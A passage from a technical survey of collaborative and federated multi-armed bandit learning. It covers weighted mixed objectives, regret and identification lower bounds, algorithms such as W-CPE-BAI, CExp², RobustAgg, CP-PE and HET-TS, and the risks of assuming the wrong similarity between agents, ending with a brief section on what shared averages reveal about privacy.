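In this model, agent $m$ gives a weight $w_{n,m}$ to the own mean of agent $n$, and the weights that each agent gives sum to 1. The mixed mean of arm $k$ for agent $m$ is then

$$\mu'_{k,m} = \sum_{n=1}^{M} w_{n,m}\,\mu_{k,n}.$$

Together the weights form a matrix $W$, which everyone knows from the start. The earlier objectives are special cases:

| Objective | Weight on own mean | Weight on each other agent |
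|---|---|---|
| Common mean | $1/M$ | $1/M$ |
| Own mean | $1$ | $0$ |
| Mixture with weight $\alpha$ | $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/M$ | $(1-\alpha)/M$ |

A matrix also allows objectives that a single $\alpha$ cannot express. Agents can differ in how much weight they give the group, and a hospital can give more weight to hospitals with similar patients. Réda and colleagues have in mind clinical trials in which several teams test the same treatments on different groups of patients. They suggest setting the weights before the trial, for example from the similarity of the groups' biomarkers.

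### The cheapest way to rule out an arm

Suppose that messages are free and every agent reports each result at once. The only loss then comes from pulling inferior arms. If agent $n$ has pulled arm $k$ $N_{k,n}$ times, the natural estimate of agent $m$'s mixed mean weights the agents' averages by $w_{n,m}$, and its variance is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{w_{n,m}^2}{N_{k,n}}.$$

An agent whose results matter a lot to $m$ therefore has to pull the arm often, or $m$'s estimate stays imprecise.

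The lower bound is the answer to an optimisation problem. Let agent $n$ pull arm $k$ about $c_{k,n}\log T$ times. With normal noise, the regret of any algorithm that does well on all problems grows at least as fast as $C^*\log T$, where

$$C^* = \min_{c}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k\ne k'_{*,m}} c_{k,m}\,\Delta'_{k,m}$$

and the numbers $c_{k,n}$ must satisfy, for every agent $m$ and arm $k$,

$$(\Delta'_{k,m})^2 \;\ge\; 2\sigma^2\sum_{n:\,k'_{*,n}\ne k} w_{n,m}^2/c_{k,n}.$$

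As before, $k'_{*,m}$ is agent $m$'s best mixed arm. For that arm, $\Delta'_{k,m}$ is its lead over the second best. "Doing well on all problems" means the same as in the Lai–Robbins bound.

The constraint comes from comparing two worlds, as in the earlier proofs. In the second world, agent $n$'s own mean for arm $k$ is higher by $\delta_n$. The arm becomes the best for agent $m$ once

$$\sum_n w_{n,m}\,\delta_n > \Delta'_{k,m}.$$

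The evidence that separates the two worlds after all the pulls is $\sum_n N_{k,n}\,\delta_n^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and an efficient algorithm needs this to be at least about $\log T$. The change that is hardest to notice makes $\delta_n$ proportional to $w_{n,m}/N_{k,n}$. It is largest for agents that matter to $m$ and have few pulls. With this choice, the evidence equals

$$\frac{(\Delta'_{k,m})^2}{2\sigma^2\sum_n w_{n,m}^2/N_{k,n}},$$

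and requiring it to be at least $\log T$ gives the constraint.

The sum leaves out agents for which arm $k$ is the best. They pull it almost all the time without regret, so they contribute almost nothing to the variance.

The bound matches the single-learner bound at both extremes. If every weight is $1/M$, the agents have the same gaps, and sharing the pulls equally minimizes the total loss. The constraint becomes $1/(Mc) \le \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the whole group makes $2\sigma^2\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls of the arm and loses $2\sigma^2\log T/\Delta$. With $\sigma=1$, the group loses $2/\Delta$ per unit of $\log T$, the same as one learner would. If each agent's objective is only its own mean, other agents' pulls don't help, and every agent loses this amount by itself, with its own gap in place of $\Delta$.

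The total loss for a common objective does not change if the average is weighted. Suppose all agents give agent $n$ the same weight $v_n$. The group loses least when each agent pulls in proportion to its weight, so an agent with 60% of the weight should make 60% of the pulls. The group's loss is then again $2\sigma^2\log T/\Delta$.

### What the bound implies for the four-arm example

At $\alpha=0.2$, with noise of 0.5 and a million steps, the optimisation problem gives these numbers for arm A:

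| | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in agent 1's objective | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Loss per pull of A | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Cheapest number of pulls of A | 15,100 | 3,300 |

The total loss from A is about 1,200. With fewer pulls, a group could not safely rule out that A's mean is higher by 0.011 for agent 1 and by 0.028 for the other two, which would make A the best arm for agent 1.

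At $\alpha=0$, the same calculation gives a loss of only 69. The large increase in PF-UCB's guarantee between $\alpha=0$ and 0.2 therefore reflects the difficulty of the problem itself, because even the best algorithm has to explore much more when one agent is nearly indifferent between two arms.

But 1,200 is still far below 46,000, and the way PF-UCB divides the pulls explains little of the difference. It divides them in proportion to the weights, so agent 1 pulls A 1.75 times as often as each of the others, while a ratio of 4.6 would minimize the loss. Dividing an otherwise ideal number of pulls in PF-UCB's proportions would add only 19% to the loss. The rest of the difference is a factor of 32 in the number of pulls, which comes from wide confidence intervals and safety margins in the proof.

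At $\alpha=0.3$, agent 1 is again nearly indifferent, but now A leads D by 0.02. To check that lead, it needs agents 2 and 3 to pull A about 1,900 times each, at a loss of 0.16 per pull. It gets their results for D without further loss, because they play D anyway. The minimum loss is about 700 in total, including about 100 from agent 1's own pulls of D. This figure is too low, because the theorem allows for changes in the means of only one arm at a time. A case where A is worse and D is also better is harder to detect, and allowing for it raises the minimum to about 1,190. In general, allowing for such double changes can at most double the bound.

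### From conjecture to theorem

Shi and colleagues had conjectured this constraint in 2021 for objectives with a single $\alpha$. The bound they could prove was weaker, because their argument changes one agent's mean at a time and treats all the others as known. Write $\beta$ for the weight on an agent's own mean and $\gamma$ for the weight on each other agent. For normal noise of size 1, they showed that regret divided by $\log T$ is eventually at least a sum with one term for each agent $m$ and each arm $k$ that is inferior for it. The term is the larger of

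$$2\beta^2/\Delta'_{k,m} \quad\text{and}\quad 2\Delta'_{k,m}\,(\gamma/\Delta'_k)^2,$$

where $\Delta'_k$ is again the smallest gap of arm $k$ among the agents for which it is inferior. As in PF-UCB's bound, the two amounts are what agent $m$ loses by exploring for itself and for the others. At $\alpha=1$ the sum matches the single-learner bound. At $\alpha=0$ it gives $2/(M\Delta)$ for each inferior arm, which is too low by a factor of $M$.

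Their conjecture instead sums the uncertainty from all agents. They checked that it gives the expected result at both extremes but left it to others to prove or disprove.

Réda and colleagues proved the conjecture for normal rewards in 2022 by changing all the agents' means at once. The least noticeable change depends on how often each agent has pulled the arm, and these counts grow with $T$, but the rule that the evidence must reach $\log T$ applies only to a fixed change as $T$ goes to infinity. The proof therefore picks out a sequence of ever longer horizons along which each agent's pulls of its inferior arms, divided by $\log T$, converge. Pulls of an agent's best arm grow in proportion to $T$, so this ratio does not converge for them. The proof avoids them by considering only changes that do not affect any agent's mean for its own best mixed arm. The original conjecture was about rewards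 in general, so it remains open for other distributions.

### Finding each agent's best mixed arm

If the agents only have to identify their best mixed arms and then stop, every pull costs the same, including pulls of the best arm. Réda and colleagues prove that the expected number of pulls is then at least $T^*\log(1/(2.4\,\delta))$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. To define $T^*$, suppose each agent $n$ pulls arm $k$ $t_{k,n}$ times, and write $V_{k,m} = \sigma^2\sum_n w_{n,m}^2/t_{k,n}$ for the variance of agent $m$'s mixed estimate. The number $T^*$ is then the smallest total of pulls for which, for every agent $m$ and every arm $k$ other than its best,

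$$V_{k,m} + V_{k'_{*,m},\,m} \;\le\; \tfrac12\,(\Delta'_{k,m})^2.$$

The paper's example has two agents and two arms. Agent 1's own mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, and agent 2's are 0.8 and 0.5. Each agent gives the other 0.9 times as much weight as itself, so it puts weight 0.53 on its own rewards and 0.47 on the other agent's. With noise of size 1, $T^*$ is about 28, compared with about 101 if each agent works alone. For an error probability of 1%, the agents therefore need at least 104 pulls with sharing and 378 without.

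Agent 2 accounts for 89 of the 101, because its own means are only 0.3 apart. Its mixed means are 0.54 apart, since agent 1 strongly prefers the same arm. The saving thus comes from looking for agent 2's best mixed arm, which is easier to identify than its own best arm. The two are the same arm here, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they will be. If agent 2's own mean for the second arm were 0.9 instead of 0.5, that arm would be its own best, but its best mixed arm would still be the first. Teams that want the best treatment for their own patients would need reliable weights before the trial begins.

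The algorithm W-CPE-BAI uses the lower bound to decide who should pull what. The server does not know the gaps, so it starts with a guess of 1 for each of them and lowers the guesses step by step. After every agent has pulled each arm once, a phase runs as follows:

1. For every arm, the server computes the smallest total of numbers $t_{k,n}$ for which $\sum_n w_{n,m}^2/t_{k,n}$ is at most the square of the guessed gap for every agent $m$.
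2. It multiplies these numbers by a confidence factor, about $2\log(1/\delta)$ plus smaller terms, and tells each agent how many more pulls it needs to reach the result.
3. The agents make these pulls and send their averages. Those that finish early wait.
4. The server computes every agent's mixed estimates and their confidence intervals. It removes an arm from an agent's list if the arm's interval lies wholly below that of another arm on the list.
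5. It halves the guesses for all arms still on an agent's list and keeps the other guesses as they are.

The algorithm stops when every agent has one arm left.

Step 1 makes every confidence width at most as large as the guessed gap, apart from rounding, so an agent is sure to drop an arm once the guess is below a quarter of the true gap. A dropped arm keeps its old guess, so an agent that has decided needs no more precision. The server can then concentrate further pulls on the agents whose data the undecided agents need. PF-UCB's schedule, by contrast, fixes the number of pulls in advance.

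With probability at least $1-\delta$, W-CPE-BAI finds every agent's best mixed arm in at most

$$\left\lceil\log_2\frac{8}{\Delta'_{\min}}\right\rceil$$

communication rounds, or nine if the smallest gap is 0.02. For small $\delta$, the number of pulls is at most of order $T^*\log(1/\Delta'_{\min})\log(1/\delta)$. This exceeds the lower bound by the factor $\log(1/\Delta'_{\min})$, which may be the price of working in phases.

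Réda and colleagues compared the method with a version of PF-UCB that they had adapted to stop once it has found the best arms. They used one randomly generated problem with three agents and six arms, an error probability of 10% and 100 runs for each value of $\alpha$. The pulls are averages:

| $\alpha$ | W-CPE-BAI: pulls | Rounds | PF-UCB version: pulls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87,900 | 5 | 109,800 | 12 |
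| 0.5 | 75,100 | 5 | 73,600 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 78,300 | 5 | 55,800 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 76,800 | 5 | 45,800 | 10 |

W-CPE-BAI always needed at most about half as many rounds as the simpler method. But it saved pulls only at $\alpha=0.4$, and at 0.7 it used two thirds more. A single bandit problem is too little evidence to say in general which values of $\alpha$ let W-CPE-BAI save pulls.

Neither method made any errors, although the setting allowed one in ten runs to fail, so both explored much more than they had to. At $\alpha=0.5$, W-CPE-BAI used 68 times as many pulls as the lower bound. Reducing the allowed error to 0.001% brought the ratio down to 12, mainly because the lower bound rose more than sevenfold while the number of pulls rose by only 29%. The term "near-optimal" therefore applies to very small error probabilities. When the smallest gap was tiny, numerical errors also prevented the software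 from computing the method's allocation.

### Why regret is harder than identification

An obvious way to keep regret low is to run W-CPE-BAI with $\delta=1/T$ and then play the arms it returns. Shidani and Vakili (2023), in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Collaborative Learning in Bandits*, prove that the regret of this method is at most of order

$$\frac{C^*}{\Delta'_{\min}}\,\log\frac{1}{\Delta'_{\min}}\,\log T.$$

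With a smallest gap of 0.02, the first fraction alone makes this 50 times as large as the lower bound.

In the regret problem, the gaps determine how precise the estimates must be, as in identification, and also how much regret each pull adds. W-CPE-BAI uses the same guess of the gap for all the arms still on the agents' lists. In the four-arm example at $\alpha=0.2$, its initial guess does not distinguish a pull of A by agent 1, which adds only 0.02 regret, from a pull of A by another agent, which adds 0.14.

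The factor $1/\Delta'_{\min}$ probably overstates the regret, because the proof counts the pulls and assigns each one the largest possible loss. This is clearly too pessimistic for agents that care only about their own means, since phased elimination discards the worst arms early and keeps the regret from each of them to order $\log T/\Delta$. For other weights, neither paper shows that the method loses a factor of $1/\Delta'_{\min}$. No algorithm yet had a guarantee that matched the lower bound.

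### Two explorations and a fallback

Shidani and Vakili supply one with CExp², short for "collaborative double exploration". It estimates the gaps first and only then decides who should explore:

1. Every agent pulls every arm $\lceil\sqrt{\log T}\rceil$ times, and the agents share their averages through the server.
2. The agents estimate all the mixed gaps. They replace any estimate below $1/\log\log T$ with that number and any estimate above $\log\log T$ with that one.
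3. They solve the regret version of the optimisation problem with these estimates, pull the arms accordingly, and share their averages again.
4. If every confidence width is less than half the corresponding estimated gap, each agent plays its best-looking arm for the rest of the run. Otherwise the agents discard their data and switch to the method based on W-CPE-BAI.

The first exploration adds regret only of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, which is negligible beside $\log T$ for large $T$. Its estimates can be wrong with probability up to $1/\log T$, which would be far too high for a final decision, but they are used only to divide the pulls. If the division is bad, the fallback has regret of order $\log T$. Since this happens with probability at most $1/\log T$, it adds at most a constant to the expected regret. The limits in step 2 prevent a very small estimated gap from causing an enormous number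 of pulls.

The resulting regret is of order $C^*\log T$, plus a term that grows as $(\log\log T)^4$. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, although the constants in the proof multiply to about 1,700. The agents communicate exactly twice with probability at least $1-1/\log T$, however small the gaps are. This lower limit would be 93% for a million steps, but the regret and communication results both apply only once $T$ is large enough.

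### How large is large enough

The proof needs $1/\log\log T$ to be at most half the smallest gap, so that step 2 does not distort the estimates. Since $\log\log T$ grows extremely slowly, this is a severe condition:

| Smallest gap | Steps required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | $5\times10^{23}$ |
| 0.25 | $10^{1{,}295}$ |
| 0.1 | a number with 211 million digits |

An agent making a million decisions per second would take about 16 billion years to reach $5\times10^{23}$ steps. Adding more agents would not shorten this time, because $T$ counts the steps of each agent.

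An even stricter condition in the proof is that the first exploration must estimate every mixed mean to within a quarter of the gap, using only $\sqrt{\log T}$ pulls per agent. For three agents with equal weights, four arms, noise of size 1 and a smallest gap of 0.5, this requires a $T$ with at least 190,000 digits.

The algorithm itself, not just its proof, has a problem at ordinary horizons. In the four-arm example at $\alpha=0$, with a million steps and noise of size 1, each agent first pulls every arm four times. The lower limit for estimated gaps is 0.38, larger than any true gap. The second exploration is then at most about 6,400 pulls of each arm per agent, and it passes the final check only if the estimated gap between A and D is above about 0.12. The true gap is 0.1, so the check almost always fails. The agents may lose up to about 12,000 on this exploration before they discard the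 data and start again with the fallback. Shidani and Vakili report no experiments that would show how often this happens on other problems.

Other algorithms share this weakness. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, point out that bounds of this type count the loss from an ideal division of pulls but not the loss from learning that division. The omitted loss grows more slowly than $\log T$, so it is negligible in the limit, but at realistic horizons it can be the larger part of the total. They note that in a standard reinforcement-learning problem with finitely many states, earlier algorithms came close to the bound only after a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states. They propose a measure of how hard the division is to learn and an algorithm whose guarantee depends on that measure. Their framework assumes that the learner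 sees its reward, which federated agents do not, so the result does not carry over directly.

The lower bound also describes regret only for very large $T$, so an algorithm can fall below it over a finite run. According to *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Thompson sampling, a standard method for single learners, can have regret below the Lai–Robbins value even over long runs. The minimum of 1,200 for arm A at $\alpha=0.2$ is the leading term of the bound, and some algorithm might lose less over a million steps. PF-UCB's 46,000 is a guarantee for a finite run. The best achievable loss for this problem over a million steps is unknown.

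Researchers have tighter finite-horizon results for related problems. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) collects several for single learners, including bounds on how often an algorithm must pull each arm in its initial phase. For groups that share exploration, *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) determines the best possible worst-case regret at any horizon of at least two steps, up to logarithmic factors. Its objective is to limit the regret of the worst-off group, so the result does not cover objectives defined by a matrix of weights. Worst-case results are also less informative about easy problems, where a good algorithm should do much better.

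### When nobody knows the weights

All these algorithms take the weights $W$ as given. If the weights express what the agents want, somebody has to choose them, as with $\alpha$. If they describe how similar the agents are, the agents could in principle learn them from feedback, but that would require additional pulls, which the lower bounds above do not include.

*Near Optimal Best Arm Identification for Clustered Bandits* (Yash, Karamchandani and Ghosh, 2025) studies a simple case in which each agent belongs to one of several clusters, and agents in the same cluster have identical own means. The ideal weights would be equal within a cluster and zero outside it, but the agents do not know which of them share a cluster.

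The first algorithm begins by having every agent explore until its estimates are precise enough to tell the clusters apart. The server groups two agents if their averages are close for every arm that either is still considering. One representative of each cluster then finds the best arm for all its members. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 agents in six clusters, an arm has a gap of 0.1 for every agent, and the clusters differ by 0.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ruling out the arm takes $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ pulls if all agents work alone. With clustering, it takes $100/0.5^2 = 400$ pulls to form the groups and $6/0.1^2 = 600$ to rule out the arm.

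The second algorithm by Yash and colleagues reverses the order of the first. It finds the best arms of randomly chosen agents until every cluster probably has a representative, and the remaining agents then compare only those few arms. Yash and colleagues prove that a variant of this algorithm needs the smallest possible number of pulls, up to a constant factor, when the number of clusters is small and fixed. In a test based on film ratings, with 100 users in six age groups, the variant used 72% fewer pulls than letting each user learn alone. With restaurant ratings, it used 65% fewer.

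These results require the clusters to be clearly separated. Each cluster must have a different best arm, and in every other cluster that arm must be worse than the cluster's own best arm by at least a margin $\eta$. The algorithm that clusters first must also know a lower bound on $\eta$. If the bound it uses is too high, it may stop exploring too early and group agents with different best arms together.

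*On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (2025) studies agents that are similar but not identical, in a model where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its known features. It gives an algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm has to know how much the agents differ, and whether a group can do equally well without this knowledge is still open.

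## Sharing information while each agent keeps its own objective

"Personalisation" has two meanings in this field. It can mean a mixed objective, in which each agent's objective includes the other agents' rewards as well as its own. It can also mean that each agent looks only for its own best arm and uses the others' results as extra evidence about its own mean rewards. Under the second meaning, the three agents in the four-arm example would settle on A, B and C respectively, and each could find its arm without any messages. Sharing results can speed up their search, but it can also mislead them.

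### When another agent's data help

Suppose agent 1 has pulled an arm $n$ times, agent 2 has pulled it $n'$ times, and their own means for it differ by $b$. Agent 1 estimates its own mean by giving weight $\lambda$ to its own average and $1-\lambda$ to agent 2's. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{n} + (1-\lambda)^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n'} + b^2\right).$$

Agent 2's data reduce the noise but add a bias of $(1-\lambda)b$. If both agents have $n$ pulls and equal weight, the mean squared error is $\sigma^2/(2n) + b^2/4$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for agent 1 alone. Pooling therefore reduces the error only while $n < 2\sigma^2/b^2$. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a difference of 0.1 between the agents, pooling helps for fewer than 50 pulls each. For arm A, where agents 1 and 2 differ by 0.6, it reduces the error after one pull each but increases it after two.

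Agent 1 can do better by choosing $\lambda$ to minimise the error. Agent 2's results are then worth

$$\frac{1}{1/n' + b^2/\sigma^2}$$

additional pulls by agent 1. This is never zero, but it is always below $\sigma^2/b^2$. At a difference of 0.1, agent 2 could pull the arm a million times and save agent 1 only 25 pulls.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, work out the errors for agents whose means are random draws with between-agent spread $\sigma_c$. The average of $b^2$ for two such agents is $2\sigma_c^2$, so the limit for plain pooling becomes $n < \sigma^2/\sigma_c^2$. They show that this limit is the same for any number of agents with equal amounts of data. In their example, $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma_c^2 = 1$, which puts the limit at ten samples. Their formulas give these squared errors for three agents:

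| Samples per agent | Alone | Plain average | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

When each agent has 25 samples, plain pooling doubles the error, while the best weights still reduce it by a fifth. But finding those weights requires knowing how much the agents differ.

### Borrowing data to rule out arms

An agent choosing between arms does not need precise means. If the others' results put one arm 0.3 below another, and no two agents' means for an arm differ by more than 0.05, the first arm is at least 0.2 worse for every agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation*, build an algorithm on this idea. They assume a known limit $\varepsilon$ on the difference between any two agents' means for the same arm. Their algorithm, RobustAgg, is a form of UCB in which an agent's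 confidence width for an arm is

$$8\sqrt{13\log T\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n'}\right)} + (1-\lambda)\varepsilon,$$

where $n'$ now counts all the other agents' pulls. At every step, each agent chooses the $\lambda$ that makes this width smallest. It stops using the others' data for an arm once the interval from its own data alone has a half-width below $\varepsilon$.

Sharing helps with arms that are more than $5\varepsilon$ below the best for at least one agent. Such an arm is more than $3\varepsilon$ below the best for every agent. If $\Delta$ is the smallest of these gaps across agents, the arm adds on the order of $\log T/\Delta + M\Delta$ to the group's regret. For any other arm, each agent incurs about as much regret as it would alone.

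Sharing therefore reduces loss the most on arms that were already easy to rule out. Suppose 20 agents with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ face one arm with a gap of 0.5 and another with a gap of 0.01. Ignoring constants, sharing reduces the group's loss on the first arm over a million steps from about 550 to 38, but the second arm still adds about 27,600.

Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm designed for this $\varepsilon$ can avoid a loss of that order on the second arm, even if the agents are identical. For one agent, that arm could be slightly better than the arm that is best for the others, and only that agent's own pulls would reveal it. It is not known whether sharing can help with arms whose gaps lie between about $\varepsilon/4$ and $5\varepsilon$.

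In simulations with 20 agents, ten arms and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, sharing clearly reduced regret when six or eight arms were far below the best, and made almost no difference when none were. When agents pooled all their data as if they were identical, their regret grew almost in proportion to time, even when only two arms were close competitors. The simulations used the constant $\sqrt2$ instead of $8\sqrt{13}$ because the proved width would require 416 times as many pulls. Each agent also saw every other agent's choices and rewards immediately, which a federated system would not normally allow.

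### Agents drawn from one population

*On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* replaces the strict limit $\varepsilon$ with a population of agents and describes arms by their features. A film, for example, might have one score for comedy and one for action. If $x$ is the list of an arm's $d$ features and $\theta_m$ is the list of weights that agent $m$ places on them, the agent's own mean is

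$$x\cdot\theta_m = x_1\theta_{m,1} + \dots + x_d\theta_{m,d}.$$

A viewer with weights 0.8 and 0.1 would rate a film with scores 0.5 and 0.5 at 0.45 on average. An agent now has to learn $d$ weights instead of $K$ separate means, so pulling one arm also gives information about others with similar features. Each agent's weights are drawn from a normal distribution with an unknown average $\bar\theta$ and a known spread $\sigma_c$ in every feature. A population average is used as before, but here only as a starting point for finding each agent's own best arm.

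The algorithm, CP-PE, works in phases with target errors of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It begins by computing a measure of how far an agent's means may lie from the population's. If no arm's feature list is longer than 1, as a vector, this is

$$h = \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log\frac{4K}{\delta}}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. (The proof also needs a factor of $M$ inside the logarithm.) As long as the target error is at least $2h$, the agents work together:

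1. They choose a small set of arms that together reveal as much as possible about all the surviving ones.
2. They divide the necessary pulls equally, so each agent makes about $1/M$ of them.
3. Each agent fits weights to its own results. The average of these fits is the estimate of $\bar\theta$.
4. They discard every arm whose estimated mean is more than twice the target error below the leader's, and halve the target.

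Once the target falls below $2h$, each agent makes all the necessary pulls of the surviving arms itself and uses only its own results.

When the arms are all vectors of length at most 1 and the noise is 1, the best possible worst-case regret per agent, which CP-PE achieves up to logarithmic factors, is of order

$$d\sqrt{T/M}, \qquad \sqrt d\,\sigma_c T, \qquad d\sqrt T$$

for $T$ below $d/(M\sigma_c^2)$, between that and $d/\sigma_c^2$, and above $d/\sigma_c^2$ respectively. The first rate is what identical agents could achieve, and the last is what each agent could achieve alone. In between, an agent loses up to about $\sqrt d\,\sigma_c$ per step because its weights differ from the average. The upper limit, $d/\sigma_c^2$, agrees with the two-agent calculation, where borrowed data were worth at most one over the squared difference for each quantity to be learned.

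For 100 agents and ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret per agent is:

| Steps | Identical agents | Spread of 0.001 | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 320 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,200 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

Every agent must try each chosen arm at least once per phase, which can increase its regret by up to about $d^2$. This increase is negligible only after about $Md^2$ steps, so the agents get the full benefit only if the spread $\sigma_c$ is well below $1/(M\sqrt d)$, which is 0.003 in this example.

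However, the last two rows may be far too pessimistic for real groups. The lower bound for longer runs comes from a population whose average weights are zero, so its members have no common preference. Suppose instead that $\bar\theta$ has length 1. If every agent played the best arm for $\bar\theta$, each would lose only about $(d-1)\sigma_c^2/2$ per step, or 45 over ten million steps, plus the loss from finding that arm. CP-PE does not take advantage of this, because its switching rule depends on the spread but not on the strength of the common preference.

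The experiments compared CP-PE with full sharing and with isolated learning, using two features, ten arms and a spread of 0.3. Full sharing did best at first, but its regret kept growing linearly with time because it made every agent use the same arm. After 15,000 steps CP-PE had the lowest regret, and its lead over isolated learning was larger with 100 agents than with two.

These results support a short period of sharing at the start, but they are weak evidence for the theory. The paper places the test in the middle range, but with these numbers that range ends after about 22 steps. The paper's printed rule would also have prevented any sharing, because it requires $h$ to be at most 0.5 for the first phase, and $h$ is about 1.3 with 100 agents. The agents usually shared for one or two phases, so the experiments apparently used a looser rule.

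### Finding each agent's best point in a continuous range

When hospitals look for the best dose of a drug, each may want the dose that suits its own patients. *Personalized Federated X-armed Bandit* lets agents share data if they know a limit $s$ on the gap between each agent's own highest mean and the highest common mean. Its algorithm, PF-PNE, splits the range into ever smaller regions, as PF-XAB does, but has two stages.

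In the first stage, the agents look for the common best point by phased elimination, dividing the pulls for each region among themselves. The stage ends when judging a region by a single point could be off by about $s$ at most.

In the second stage, each agent starts again from the whole range. It tests the regions that the server discarded, since one of them may contain its own best point, and drops a region only if its own results are also clearly worse. For regions that survived the first stage, it uses the group's averages instead of its results and does not test them further at that level of detail. It searches finer levels alone.

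The regret per agent is at most of order

$$M^{-1/(d+2)}\,T^{(d+1)/(d+2)} + T^{(d'+1)/(d'+2)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, if $s$ is small enough and points that are nearly best for the group are also nearly best, to within about $s$, for every agent. Here $d$ again describes how many near-best regions there are, and is the same for all agents for simplicity. The number $d'$ counts only regions that are nearly best for some agent but not for the group, so it is at most $d$.

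With ten agents, a million steps, $d=1$ and $d'=0$, the bound is about 5,600, compared with 10,000 for an agent alone. For these values, the limit $s$ must be at most about 0.025, ignoring a constant. But $d$ is often 0, which makes $d'$ 0 as well. The second term is then as large as the regret of a single learner, so the bound does not guarantee any gain from sharing.

PF-PNE had the lowest average regret in tests on three artificial functions, randomly shifted for each agent, and on tuning a landmine detector. Two of the other federated methods look for the common best point, so they were not designed for this task. The comparison with a single learner is fairer, but that learner used a different search method, so running PF-PNE without its first stage would have shown more clearly how much of the improvement came from sharing.

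### When agents can reach only some arms

Agents may also need different arms because they have access to different ones. A vaccine may be approved in only some countries, and a shop may stock only some brands. *Federated Best Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Clients* (Chen, Karthik and colleagues, 2022) defines an arm's value as its mean reward averaged over all the agents with access to it. Each agent looks for the arm with the highest value among those available to it. Its objective is therefore still a common mean, but the mean is taken over a different group of agents for each arm.

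This affects how well averaging removes bias. Chen and colleagues give the example of reviewers who each score some of the papers submitted to a conference. A generous reviewer who read every paper would not change the ranking. But suppose reviewer 3 correctly scores paper P at 0.5 and paper Q at 0.6. Reviewer 1, who adds 0.3 to every score, reads only P of the two, and an unbiased reviewer 2 reads only Q. P then averages 0.65 and Q 0.6, so reviewer 3 wrongly picks P, although reviewer 3's own scores ranked Q higher.

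The algorithm, HET-TS, pulls arms so as to reduce the uncertainty about each arm's value in proportion to its gap. The server sends everyone one number $G_k$ per arm, and agent $m$ aims to spend a share

$$\frac{G_k}{\sum_{j\in S_m}G_j}$$

of its pulls on arm $k$, where $S_m$ is the set of arms it can reach. The agents report at steps that grow by a factor of $1+\lambda$ each time, with $\lambda$ now a setting for how rarely they report. For very small error probabilities, the time needed is at most $2(1+\lambda)$ times the lower bound for any algorithm.

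Chen and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can stay within a constant factor of the best possible time only if the ratio between successive reporting times is bounded. This allows doubling the interval between reports, as FEDELIM does, but rules out making each reporting time the square of the previous one.

In a test on film ratings with 48 countries and 19 genres, HET-TS needed about 32,500 steps, an eighth of the number needed when agents picked arms uniformly at random. Agents shared their results under both methods, so the difference comes from the choice of arms. The test also suggests that the theory applies only to extremely small error probabilities. Lowering the allowed error probability $\delta$ from about 1 in 22,000 to $10^{-434}$ increased the number of steps by only 18%, although in theory the number eventually grows in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$.

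### What happens when the assumed similarity is wrong

HET-TS does not require the agents' means to be similar, but it does rely on averages over different groups being comparable. The other three methods need a number that describes how similar the agents are:

| Method | Required number | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustAgg | Largest difference between two agents' means for an arm | An agent may abandon its best arm because of others' data | Agents mostly learn alone |
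| CP-PE | Spread of weights in the population | The group may permanently discard an agent's best arm | Agents stop sharing too early |
| PF-PNE | Largest difference between an agent's highest mean and the group's | An agent may reject its best region after comparing it with a group average it cannot reach itself | Agents skip most or all of the shared search |

Setting the value too low is the more dangerous mistake because the resulting loss can grow in proportion to time, while setting it too high mainly wastes the opportunity to share information.

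An algorithm cannot in general avoid the choice by learning the number as it goes. Wang and colleagues prove this for algorithms whose regret grows no faster than $T^{1-c}$, for some fixed $c > 0$, however much the agents differ. On any problem where all means are close to ½, such an algorithm must have regret of about the same order as learners working alone, even if the agents are identical. The prospects are better when agents are drawn from one population, because the server can estimate the spread from their reports.

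The result also allows gains when the gaps are too small for the logarithmic bound to matter. Wang and colleagues run several copies of RobustAgg with different values of $\varepsilon$ and gradually favour those that do well. For 20 agents and ten arms, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the group a worst-case regret of about $30\sqrt T$ if all arms but one are clearly bad, compared with $63\sqrt T$ for isolated learners. If no arm is clearly bad, the group's regret rises to $200\sqrt T$. They suspect that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when the similarity between agents is unknown.

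## What private feedback protects, and what false reports can do

In federated algorithms, agents send the server summaries instead of individual rewards, and *Federated X-Armed Bandit* gives privacy as the reason. But a summary can still reveal a lot about an agent. It can also be false, and the server has no raw data to check it against.

### What averages reveal

After a few hundred pulls of each arm, agent 1 in the four-arm example would report averages close to 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. These averages reveal agent 1's own means and best arm to the server. If the agent is one person's phone and the arms are films, the averages measure how much that person likes each film.

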